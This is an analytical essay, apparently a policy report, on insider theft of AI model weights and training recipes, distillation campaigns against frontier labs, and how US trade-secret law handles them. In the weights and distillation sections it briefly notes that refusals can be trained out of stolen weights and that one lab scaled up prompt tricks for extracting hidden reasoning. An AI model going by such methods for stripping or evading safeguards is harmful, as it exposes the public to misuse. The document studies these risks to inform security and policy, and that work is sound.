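MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old designers, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, even though the documents would survive. Building them again would partly be "reinvention". In The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

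The nuclear evidence is hard to interpret because building a bomb takes much more than know-how. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of the other requirements, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and a test site. Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Much of the time in between went into producing plutonium, so we can't infer from the four-year gap how long it took to learn what Fuchs hadn't written down.

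Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes a counter-example from the 1960s. The Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to design a credible bomb from unclassified sources. They reportedly succeeded after a few years, but they didn't have to build it. Of the four layers, they worked out the idea and many of the settings from public material, but never reached the stage where Collins's laser builders got stuck.

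### How much of this applies to AI

A training run should depend less on tacit knowledge than a laser does, because nearly everything about the run is in files. A detail like the length of the laser's wire is usually recorded as a line of code or a setting. Someone with the complete code, settings and data, and the same kinds of chips, has most of what the original team had. The gaps come from missing files, different hardware, and a lack of the judgement needed when a run behaves strangely.

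MacKenzie and Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people haven't formulated explicitly "and perhaps cannot", which covers both what can't be written down and what simply hasn't been. Much of what an AI lab's engineers know seems to be the second kind. "We dropped that idea because of a bug" is easy to write, and often somebody did write it, in a chat message or in the notes on an experiment. As AI tools transcribe more meetings and summarise more conversations, labs will probably write down more of this know-how without meaning to. That will make it easier to steal as a file, but also make the theft more likely to leave a record.

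The other sort, such as a feel for which odd results matter, is harder to write down. No study like Collins's seems to have measured how much a team loses when it has a frontier training recipe but not the people who made it, so any estimate of this obstacle's size is a guess. It is probably real, but smaller than in building lasers and much smaller than in making weapons.

### Hiring the person

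Tacit knowledge protects a lab against outsiders better than against its own former staff, because another company can hire the people who have it. Collins's findings support this. The laser builders needed long contact with someone who had made one work, and a new colleague from the successful laboratory provides that. A hacker who steals a lab's code gets no such help, but a departing engineer who takes the same code can explain it, replace missing pieces, and recognise a failure she has seen before.

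The files and the engineer are also worth more together. An engineer who copies nothing will forget exact values and may misremember which of two experiments failed. A settings file would correct her memory, and she could explain why those settings were chosen. Even if she remembers something useful, she may not be legally allowed to use it.

But one engineer carries only part of a lab's know-how, because labs divide the work. Someone who spent three years filtering data may not know why the cluster software restarts jobs the way it does, and the colleague who knows may have stayed behind. In a review of Collins's 2010 book on tacit knowledge, Taber explains that Collins thinks an important form of it belongs to a society and not to any individual. Collins was writing about things like interpreting a social situation, though, so the idea doesn't apply neatly to a training run.

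Levandowski took both files and know-how with him, but his new company's first sensor never became a working prototype. One hardware project is weak evidence about software, however. A company can also try to get the rest of the know-how by hiring more of the team.

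## What a recipient can do with stolen weights and with a stolen recipe

An engineer who takes a model's weights to a new employer gives it a finished model, whereas a stolen training recipe gives it a way to make models but nothing to run until it has trained one. Which theft helps more depends largely on the chips, data and staff the recipient already has, so a start-up with a few rented servers, a rival lab with a large training cluster and a state would each value the two differently.

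### What weights give

Sella Nevo argued in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published that weights bring together everything expensive about making a model. He cited estimates that computing cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A lab also pays for data, staff and infrastructure, and a thief who has the weights avoids all these costs. RAND's earlier study of how to protect weights, which Nevo led, also describes them as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and compute.

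Running the model is cheap by comparison. Nevo estimated that it usually costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Someone who generated 10,000 tokens a day would usually spend less than 5 cents a day. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Mistral Large 4 would fit in the memory of six chips with 200 GB each, so one rented server could run the model for a small group. But serving a million users who each generated 10,000 tokens a day would cost up to $18 million a year.

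A lab that serves a model can monitor what customers ask, block some requests and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this with a stolen copy running on somebody else's server. Labs also train models to refuse certain requests, but Nevo pointed out that a thief can remove those refusals with a little further training.

A thief can adapt a stolen model to new tasks, but its weights reveal only part of the recipe behind it and don't give the thief the lab's next model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness (2024) that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe wouldn't do much for China. He worried more about the weights of a future model that could do AI research by itself. A country that stole those weights could use the model to do its own AI research and work out new recipes.

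### What a recipe gives

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some insights are more valuable than any single model because a recipient can apply them to successive generations of models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Someone who stole the core of this method before researchers published it would not have gained a model to run, but could have made every language model they trained much easier to use.

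To carry out a stolen recipe, a thief needs enough compute, data and skilled engineers. A thief without these could still sell the recipe or use part of it to fill a particular gap. Some methods need far fewer resources than others. A small team could apply post-training techniques, or methods for getting better answers out of a finished model, to a model that anyone can download.

AI labs use most of their computing budget for experiments, according to Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A recipient that had a lab's negative results could skip some of those experiments, although it might want to repeat the surprising ones.

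Aschenbrenner named algorithmic secrets and weights as the two assets that labs must protect, and thought the secrets more urgent. In his view, a lab can wait to guard weights at the highest level until it has a model that warrants it, but it is already developing the methods for that model. He estimated that stealing the secrets would be worth more to China than a training cluster ten times larger.

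### Putting a number on a lead

Suppose that methods improve every year so that the same result takes g times less compute. If a lab's methods are t years ahead of the recipient's, the lab gets more out of each chip by this factor:

gain in effective compute = g^t

A recipient who stole all those methods and could use them would get the same gain.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take g from a 2024 study by Ho and others, which found that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is close to a threefold gain per year. Epoch AI estimated a gain of about sixfold per year in December 2025. A six-month lead (t = 0.5) gives a gain of 3^0.5 ≈ 1.7 on the first estimate or 6^0.5 ≈ 2.4 on the second.

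| Lead in methods | Gain if g = 3 | Gain if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 |
| 2 years | 9 | 36 |

A stolen recipe multiplies the effect of whatever compute the recipient has. With a six-month lead in methods, a rival lab that spends $100 million on a training run would do as well as if it had spent $170 million to $240 million. A start-up that spends $1 million would do as well as if it had spent $1.7 million to $2.4 million, so the same recipe is worth a hundred times as much to the lab.

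Aschenbrenner's tenfold figure requires a long lead. He assumed gains of about 3.2-fold a year, so a tenfold advantage takes two years to build up and a hundredfold one takes four. At g = 6, tenfold takes about 15 months. He did expect American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and he counted some further gains on top of the 3.2. But with a six-month lead, the advantage is closer to twofold than tenfold. That is still worth a lot of money, and it is comparable to the threefold rise in computing costs that he thought American export controls might impose on Chinese labs.

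The formula assumes that the thief gets everything, which one departing engineer could rarely do. If she took methods that account for a quarter of a six-month lead, the gain would be between 15% and 25%. The gain also shrinks with time. Three months after stealing a six-month lead, the recipient is only three months ahead of what it would have known anyway, and after six months it has no advantage left. Epoch AI uses three months as a rough length for a training run, so the recipient might get one or two good runs out of the theft. It can keep using the stolen methods in later models, but they stop being an advantage once everyone else has them.

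In other ways the formula probably understates the loss, because some methods let a lab do things that more compute wouldn't have achieved. Aschenbrenner expected such cases because he thought labs would run short of training text and need new ideas to get past the shortage. Epoch AI says getting models to reason before answering gave a much larger boost than most other innovations. A lab that had stolen the method early would have gained far more than 1.7-fold for as long as it had the method to itself.

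The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, has published much higher figures of 16 to 60 times a year, which would make a six-month lead worth between 4-fold and nearly 8-fold in the formula. But these figures measure what MIRI calls catch-up progress, or how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model's abilities falls for those who come later. Latecomers can, without any theft, read what others have published since, train on the answers of stronger models, and aim at a target already shown to be reachable. Ho and others also held performance fixed, but they measured how well models predict text, where these advantages help less. A stolen recipe is worth only what the recipient couldn't have got in other ways, so MIRI's range is a poor choice for g.

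### Three recipients

| | Start-up with a few servers | Rival lab with a large cluster | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working model, which is hard to explain to customers and investors | Little that its own models lack, but a useful teacher for them | Use that no company can watch or cut off, including of unreleased models |
| Recipe | Cheap methods to apply to public models; the rest is mostly too expensive | More from each training run until others catch up | Depends on whether the country has labs that can train large models |
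| What it could get legally | Paid access, or a public model that it can download | Published research, new hires and its own experiments | Public models, and paid access if providers allow it |

An honest start-up has little reason to want stolen weights, because it can pay for access to the same model. Running its own copy would save fees, but it could never admit where the copy came from. A criminal group cares less about having to hide the source, and it gains more from a model that no provider can switch off. For a small company, the most useful part of a stolen recipe may be the methods for serving a model cheaply.

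A rival lab with its own models would find stolen weights awkward to use. It couldn't sell the stolen model without risking exposure, and it can't copy a few good abilities from one set of weights into another. It could study the architecture and train its own models on the stolen model's answers to an unlimited number of questions. The recipe is worth more to this lab because it has the chips to use it right away, and a stolen method is easier to hide than a stolen model.

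What a state could do with stolen weights or a stolen recipe depends largely on whether it has strong AI labs. A government with such labs could pass a recipe to several of them to use in their own training runs. It could also collect pieces from many insiders over the years, which would make up for how little each one knows. A government without such labs would do better with weights, because a hacking unit or intelligence service needs only enough hardware to run the model for its own staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly say that the value of insights varies more between attackers than the value of weights does.

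### Whether secrets spread too fast to be worth guarding

If rivals work out a lab's methods within months anyway, t stays small and guarding the methods achieves little. There is decent evidence that ideas spread fast. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI suggests that part of the effect is psychological, because once one lab has shown that something works, others put real effort into copying it.

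Epoch AI concludes that labs with about a tenth of the big labs' compute probably can't catch up by copying. The big labs can copy the small ones too, and a lab that copies a method still has to train a new model while its rivals move ahead. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them most of the research. Epoch AI doesn't conclude that labs can stop guarding their methods.

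The well-known cases probably make methods seem to spread faster than they usually do. Anyone could see that o1 reasoned at length, and DeepMind had announced what AlphaFold 2 could do. Competitors get no such hint about a rule for filtering training data, and methods that stay secret don't appear in case studies. If ideas spread because researchers gossip and change jobs, a lab could also slow the spread by restricting who knows its methods.

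Aschenbrenner argued that tight secrecy is possible. He wrote that quantitative trading firms have kept their methods secret for years, although people at such firms had told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to wipe out a firm's advantage. He guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough. Secrecy may be easier for trading firms, since their staff don't expect to publish and have less reason to discuss their work outside the company.

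Guarding secrets also slows research, and the formula gives a rough estimate of the delay. A lab that works 10% more slowly loses about five weeks of progress a year, which would use up a two-month lead in under two years and a six-month lead in five. Aschenbrenner accepted that a 10% slowdown could hurt a single lab in competition with others, but thought it worthwhile for the country if every lab accepted it. That argument depends on how much would otherwise leak, which nobody knows.

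In 2024 he predicted that the gap between private and open models would widen a lot within a couple of years, because the leading labs had stopped publishing, but Epoch AI's 2026 comparison shows a fairly constant lag. Leaks could explain this, and so could independent discovery, heavy spending by the followers, or training on the leaders' outputs. Epoch AI thinks the gap could still grow as American companies build larger data centres, and quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, as saying that the gap between the US and China may already be widening.

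The argument that secrets spread too fast for theft to matter much applies well to ideas that a product reveals and to recipients who would soon have found the method anyway. It applies poorly to hidden methods and to negative results, which other labs have no reason to publish.

### How long stolen weights stay valuable

Stolen weights lose their advantage once an equally good model is free to download. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. For a recipient who can't buy access to the closed model, four months from its release is a reasonable first estimate of how long the weights keep their advantage.

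The actual lead depends on what the thief takes and when. If an insider takes the weights two months before release, the recipient has a lead of about six months over public models. An old checkpoint may be useless. The estimate also assumes that companies will keep releasing strong open models, which they may not. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases and that Meta has gone back and forth. If a lab keeps its best model private, the stolen weights could also stay ahead of anything public for longer than the average lag suggests.

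In his 2024 interview, Nevo said that stolen weights might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. That estimate now looks too high for anyone who can download the best open models, unless the gap between those and the best closed models widens. It may have been fair for an attacker who had to build a model from nothing.

Nevo also said that a model's age matters much less if the worry is misuse. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after the company has a better one.

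The misuse cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) support him up to a point. Between December 2025 and August 2026, hackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but the company found no malicious hacking with its more powerful Fable and Mythos models. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. In another case, attackers went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. These attackers did serious damage without the strongest model available. But Anthropic could ban their accounts, which would not stop a group with its own copy of the weights.

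A stolen model becomes less useful to cyber attackers for finding unknown software flaws as defenders use newer models to find and fix the same flaws. It should stay useful much longer for writing convincing emails, sorting stolen files and breaking into systems that nobody has updated, because many organisations are slow to update. Anthropic considers AI's effect on the speed and breadth of attacks a greater risk than its use to develop new ways of breaking in.

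Help with a biological weapon would age more slowly still, since there is no software update for people. Vaccines and treatments can take years.

A stolen model adds little danger once a public model can do the same harmful thing, because an attacker can download the public one instead. The four-month lag of open models reflects general performance on a range of tests, and the lag on a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. A lab deciding how long to guard an old model should therefore consider when a public model will match its most dangerous abilities, rather than where it ranks among the lab's own products.

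### What the AI 2027 forecast assumes

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, sets out its assumptions about theft and treats methods as much harder to protect than weights. He counts a leak as serious if an attacker gets 1 kB of the most important 10 kB a lab produced in the past month. He assumes that around 1,000 employees at the leading American company have fairly broad access to such material and can probably reproduce it from memory. He expects that number to reach about 2,000 in 2026.

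Dean compares this with an attacker who has to remove 2 TB of weights in a month, and says the volumes differ by a factor of around a million, though his own figures give two billion. His argument still holds, because either difference is far too large for the same limit on outgoing data to protect both.

He also assumes that 0.5% of American employees with access are initially working for the other side, which he says roughly matches the rate of spies among the most important Manhattan Project staff. He forecasts a peak of 1% in 2026, or 20 out of 2,000 people.

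In the scenario, China stays about six months behind the best American models until early 2027, when it steals the weights of the leading one. The US government finds out within a month and helps the company tighten its security. So Dean assumes that methods are easy to steal but that China still trails by six months. Both can be true if China lacks the compute to make full use of what it steals, as in Epoch AI's account of labs with a tenth of the compute. China closes much of the gap only by stealing the weights, because by then the model can speed up AI research. Aschenbrenner has a similar worry.

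The forecast consists of judgements partly informed by anonymous polls of security professionals, and the theft it predicts is still some months away. Its figure of six months is plausible compared with Epoch AI's four. Dean measures from the models American companies use internally, which are ahead of their released ones. His definitions cover the theft of weights and of secrets, so a rival learning from a model's answers wouldn't count as either.

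### Distillation as a way around theft

A rival can also get some of a model's abilities by distillation, training its own model on that model's answers. In the original technical sense, the rival's model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that the stronger model (the teacher) gives to every possible next word. Customers of an AI service usually see only the text, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most current distillation as training on synthetic data. A lab's limits on outgoing data don't stop distillation, because the lab sells the answers to its customers.

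Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude in breach of its terms. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

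By September, Anthropic had found campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. These peaked at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba wanted Claude's written reasoning, which is more useful for training than the final answer alone. Another lab sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different trick to get at the reasoning, and then scaled up the tricks that worked.

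Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens. It says developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion, so 100 billion would be far more than enough for a useful effect. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, its 150,000 exchanges totaled a little over 1 billion tokens, a modest amount. However, Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and DeepSeek may have used other companies' models more.

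The importance of distillation to these companies is disputed. A 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, calls it the core of their strategy, but the advisory's evidence is uneven. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, though both came out months after R1's release in early 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates, but it could not have used them for the original R1. China called the accusations unfounded and said that distillation is common across the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

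The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) takes the opposite view, that outputs from frontier models are very good for getting a new model started on reasoning but are far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to these models would be a temporary setback, worse for independent labs than for big technology companies with their own data. The strongest open models can now also serve as teachers, as Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today*, so a developer can distil without using Claude or GPT.

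Epoch AI's estimate falls between these views. Epoch guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation makes a lab's compute several times more effective, but less than ten times.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite threefold yearly gains from methods and fivefold yearly growth in training compute, which together increase effective compute about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a four-month lag is a gap of about 2.5-fold in effective compute (15^(1/3)). If the followers really train with a tenth of the leaders' compute, they would have to be getting about four times as much from each unit of it. Distillation could account for much of that advantage, along with clever engineering. Part of the advantage may not be real, since a model can do better on public tests than in ordinary use, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models are especially prone to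 this.

A student model also performs worse than the model it learns from, and smaller students lose more. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Good reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, and the follower has to pay for that training. Anthropic says that distilling at scale takes advanced chips. It has an interest in saying so because it supports limits on chip exports to China, but training any large model does require many chips.

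Stolen weights would give a rival lab more than distillation does. The rival would have the whole model, including the probabilities and reasoning that the original lab tries to hide, and could query it as often as it liked. But distillation lets the rival train its own model, in whatever size and design it prefers, and repeat the process whenever the original lab releases something better. Weights that an engineer took once would be out of date within months.

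A thief can train the refusals out of stolen weights, and a model distilled from the lab's model may never acquire them. Anthropic says that in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about those subjects. It hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to judge how large the effect is.

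A rival lab has much less reason to bribe an engineer for the weights of a model that anyone can use, because it can distil the model instead. It can't do this with models that the public can't reach. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models, probably because rival labs had no accounts that could query them. If companies restrict more of their best models to selected customers, as Epoch AI thinks they might, rivals will have few ways to get them except through an insider. Rivals also have few other ways to get training recipes, which an outsider can only partly reconstruct from a model's answers.

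## How the law treats copied files, weights and remembered methods

American law protects a lab's weights, code and written recipes mainly as trade secrets. An engineer who copies files takes a serious legal risk, but a lab has much more trouble pursuing one who only remembers a method. The lab may also have little recourse against an engineer's new employer, judging by xAI's failed lawsuit against OpenAI.

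### What a claimant or prosecutor has to prove

Two federal statutes matter most. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing a trade secret a crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016 lets the owner sue. Both rely on the definitions in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), under which almost any technical or business information is a trade secret if it passes three tests:

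- Others who could profit from the information don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.
- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

Before 2016, whether information counted as secret under the criminal law depended on whether "the public" knew it. It now depends on whether people who could profit from the information know it, which for a training method means other AI labs. A trick that every large lab already uses is therefore not a secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

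A company that sues under the DTSA must also prove misappropriation, meaning that the defendant wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used the secret. Acquiring it counts only if the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breaking a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. A lab that works out a rival's method by studying the rival's product therefore does not violate the statute. The law is less clear on distillation through fraudulent accounts, because misrepresentation is an improper means.

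Prosecutors have to prove more than civil plaintiffs do, and beyond reasonable doubt. For ordinary theft of trade secrets, the thief must be aware that the theft will injure the owner and benefit someone else, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). Prosecutors don't have to prove that the thief used the secret. The statute covers downloading, uploading, photographing and communicating it, so photographs of a screen, like those taken at TSMC, would count.

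### A repository, a checkpoint and a memory

A copied code repository is the easiest of the three to take to court. Logs usually record who downloaded it, and an engineer who moves it to a personal account has normally broken a signed agreement. The dispute is more likely to be about which parts are secret, since a lab's code mixes its own inventions with public libraries and routine programming. Waymo had the same difficulty with its list of 121 trade secrets.

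The lab may get some help from the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for federal juries in California and other western states. It allows a novel combination of generally known information to be a trade secret. This suits data pipelines, where each filtering rule may be familiar but the selection and order are not.

No American court seems to have ruled on the theft of a frontier model's weights. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) lists proprietary code, architectures, training data and optimisation methods as typical AI trade secrets, but not weights. Weights still fit the legal definition of a trade secret comfortably. They are technical information in electronic form, outsiders don't know them, and a lab that keeps them on a few guarded servers should easily meet the requirement to take reasonable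 measures to protect their secrecy. An unfinished checkpoint could also qualify, because the definition covers information with potential economic value.

A lab would struggle to claim that its model weights were still secret after they had leaked, as LLaMA's did when somebody posted them on a public message board. It could sue the person who leaked them, but could do little about the thousands who downloaded them later.

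Memorizing a trade secret instead of copying it is not in itself a defence. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction covers facts that an employee learned on the job "by memorization or some other means", if they pass the three tests for a trade secret. Personal skills, talents and abilities that the employee developed on the job are not trade secrets.

The distinction between facts and skills is sometimes clear in a training recipe. The exact proportions of a data mixture are a fact, while a feel for when an error curve looks wrong is a skill. Knowledge that a certain approach failed is harder to classify. It is a fact, and possibly an expensive one to learn, but an engineer uses it by avoiding that approach, which leaves very little evidence.

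An engineer also commits no theft by remembering a method she had to learn for her job. The legal wrong begins when she discloses or uses it without her old employer's consent, probably in a meeting that employer doesn't know about. If the method then appears in her new employer's system, the new employer can say it found the method independently, and that may be true.

| | Copied repository | Copied checkpoint | Method recalled from memory |
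|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a trade secret? | Parts of it | Very probably, until the weights become public | Specific facts can be, general skill can't |
| Reasonable measures | Hard to show if most staff could open it | Easy to show if few people could copy it | Confidentiality agreements and limits on who learned it |
| Evidence of taking | Download and transfer logs | Logs, and a very large transfer | Usually none |
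| Evidence of use | Shared quirks and errors in the code | Comparing the two models' answers | Testimony, messages or a suspiciously fast result |
| Likely defence | The files were routine or already public | Somebody else leaked it | Skill, common knowledge or independent discovery |

### Ding's defence

Linwei Ding's trial tested this definition on AI infrastructure designs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), his lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jury that the 105 documents at issue met no part of it. She said that Google had already published much of the technology in its patents, and that some documents, such as an image of a cartoon, shouldn't have been marked confidential. She also said that the information had little value without the billions of dollars Google had spent on infrastructure, and compared it to one piece of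 a complex puzzle.

The defence also argued in closing that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that the company's labelling was incoherent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

Krsulich argued more broadly that prosecutors were turning Google's rules for employees into criminal law. "You can be a bad employee," she said. "That is not a crime." That is true of someone who emails work home to finish it over the weekend, who may break a company rule but doesn't intend to benefit anyone else at the owner's expense. Prosecutors needed evidence of that intent, and they had Ding's start-up, his pitch to investors that he could replicate Google's platform, and his efforts to hide what he was doing.

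The jury rejected this defence after three hours of deliberation, and the judge later left the seven theft convictions in place. Juries don't give reasons, but this one must have found a trade secret in each of the seven categories.

The argument about patents was probably weaker than it sounds, because a chip patent seldom contains the detailed specifications and performance figures that engineers write for each other. The puzzle argument is partly convincing about what Zhisuan could have built. But under the statute, a secret only has to be worth something to a competitor, even if it isn't enough to build a product, and prosecutors said the documents would have let Ding skip large parts of the design process.

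If the figure of 160,000 is right, the jury accepted Google's secrecy measures as reasonable even though they gave access to most of a very large company. Other labs could take some comfort from that, but the jury also heard that Ding had lied to an investigator and had an intern scan his badge. Jurors might have looked harder at Google's labels if Ding had been more sympathetic. His appeal is pending, so the verdict may not stand.

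### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, a month after it sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. Its theory was that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff in order to get its secrets. OpenAI (2025) described the suit as one more in a series of meritless cases brought by Elon Musk, who owns xAI.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI twice, on 24 February and 15 June 2026. Both rulings came before the parties had exchanged evidence, when a judge assumes that the facts the claimant alleges are true and asks whether they plausibly amount to a legal wrong. Lin therefore found only that xAI hadn't alleged enough to proceed, and didn't decide whether OpenAI was innocent.

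xAI's first complaint pointed to eight people who had left at around the same time, and accused two of them of copying source code. Both had used an encrypted messaging app to talk to the same OpenAI recruiter. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," Lin wrote in February, according to the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026).

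The allegations about the other employees were weaker. xAI claimed that two had kept work chats on their own devices and later shared information from them with an unidentified third party, and that another had tried and failed to open an internal xAI document after joining OpenAI, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

Employers are often liable for what their staff do as part of the job, but that rule didn't help xAI either. Lin gave her provisional reasons before the February hearing, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026). Li never worked at OpenAI. The second engineer allegedly copied code to his own device a day after accepting OpenAI's offer, about a month before he started there, and xAI had no facts suggesting that he used it in his new job. Lin thought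 holding OpenAI liable anyway would come very close to punishing "mere possession".

xAI's second attempt concerned a training recipe much more directly. It alleged that OpenAI had asked Li to give a presentation about his work as part of the hiring process, and that his slides included details of xAI's training recipes and checkpoints, which training methods had worked best, and what problems had come up. The first page was marked confidential. If this is true, it is the closest any public case has come to the theft of a training recipe on its own, and the recipe left through a job interview.

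The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* explains why this still failed. Lin held that asking a candidate about past work is a routine part of hiring and doesn't by itself encourage candidates to reveal secrets. xAI hadn't shown that the interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing secrets. The complaint didn't make clear how much detail Li gave or whether he showed the slides. The word "confidential" might also have referred to Li's agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment private.

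Lin added that OpenAI wouldn't have been liable on these allegations even if it had known. In her view, acquiring a secret under the DTSA requires active conduct, and merely hearing one in a presentation isn't enough. She did not let xAI amend its complaint again.

This reading of "acquire" isn't settled. xAI relied on an appeals court decision that used a broader dictionary meaning. That decision concerned Idaho's statute, and Lin decided that it didn't apply.

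Her approach protects ordinary job interviews, which is important in an industry where people change employers often. But it also lets a lab learn a good deal from candidates with little legal risk, as long as it doesn't ask for secrets and nobody clearly labels them as confidential. Labelling would help a former employer. Lin contrasted the case with one in which the defendant allegedly received a report with the owner's name and "Confidential" on its cover and a warning not to show it to others.

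Under the statute, a lab that used what it had heard could be liable, depending on what it knew when it used or disclosed the secret. A prompt warning from the former employer could therefore make later use much riskier.

### Proving that a rival used the secret

A claimant usually has to use outside evidence to show that its secrets were used before it can see the defendant's files. Sarah Tishler of the law firm Beck Reed Riden gives examples in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. In one software case, the rival's program had the same oddities and bugs as the claimant's. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a rival self-driving car company demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after an employee left the claimant. The claimant's expert said that nobody could have developed this independently so fast. The rival had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as the claimant.

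Tishler argues that such evidence will be harder to find in AI cases, partly because developers themselves don't fully understand how their models work. That limited understanding is less of an obstacle than she suggests, because to show that a rival followed a stolen recipe, a claimant needs the rival's settings files and training logs, not an explanation of how the finished model reasons. The obstacle is getting access to those files, and Lin refused to let xAI wait for evidence from its other lawsuit before amending its complaint.

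Rapid improvement is also poor evidence of theft in AI. WeRide's argument depended on there being no innocent way to improve so fast, but new AI models appear every few months, and competitors can improve quickly by reading papers, training on another model's answers or hiring well.

Stolen weights should be easier to recognise than a stolen recipe. A copied model will give nearly the same next-word probabilities as the original, and some resemblance would probably survive light retraining. The lab would have to query the copy to check, though, and a state using it in private wouldn't allow that.

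### What remains against individuals

Neither of Lin's rulings cleared the employees. In February she wrote that xAI might have claims against "a couple" of them, and xAI has a separate case against Li. The judge in that case temporarily restricted Li's work and made a preliminary finding that xAI was likely to succeed against him, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. Li has refused to say whether he shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI, citing his constitutional right against self-incrimination.

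OpenAI withdrew its job offer after the order. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, points out that this weakened xAI's other lawsuit, because someone who never started work at OpenAI can't have used xAI's code there. A lab that acts quickly to stop a leak may therefore lose its claim against the new employer. Acting quickly is probably still the better choice, since a court can order damages later but can't make a rival's engineers forget a method.

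An engineer who copies files may face a civil suit, an order restricting her work and a criminal prosecution, while the company that stood to gain from the files may face none of these. This should deter engineers from copying files, but it does less to make hiring companies careful.

### Why engineers in California can change jobs freely

In many places an employer can use a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where most of the leading American labs have their headquarters, has refused to enforce such promises since the nineteenth century, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code now voids any contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession.

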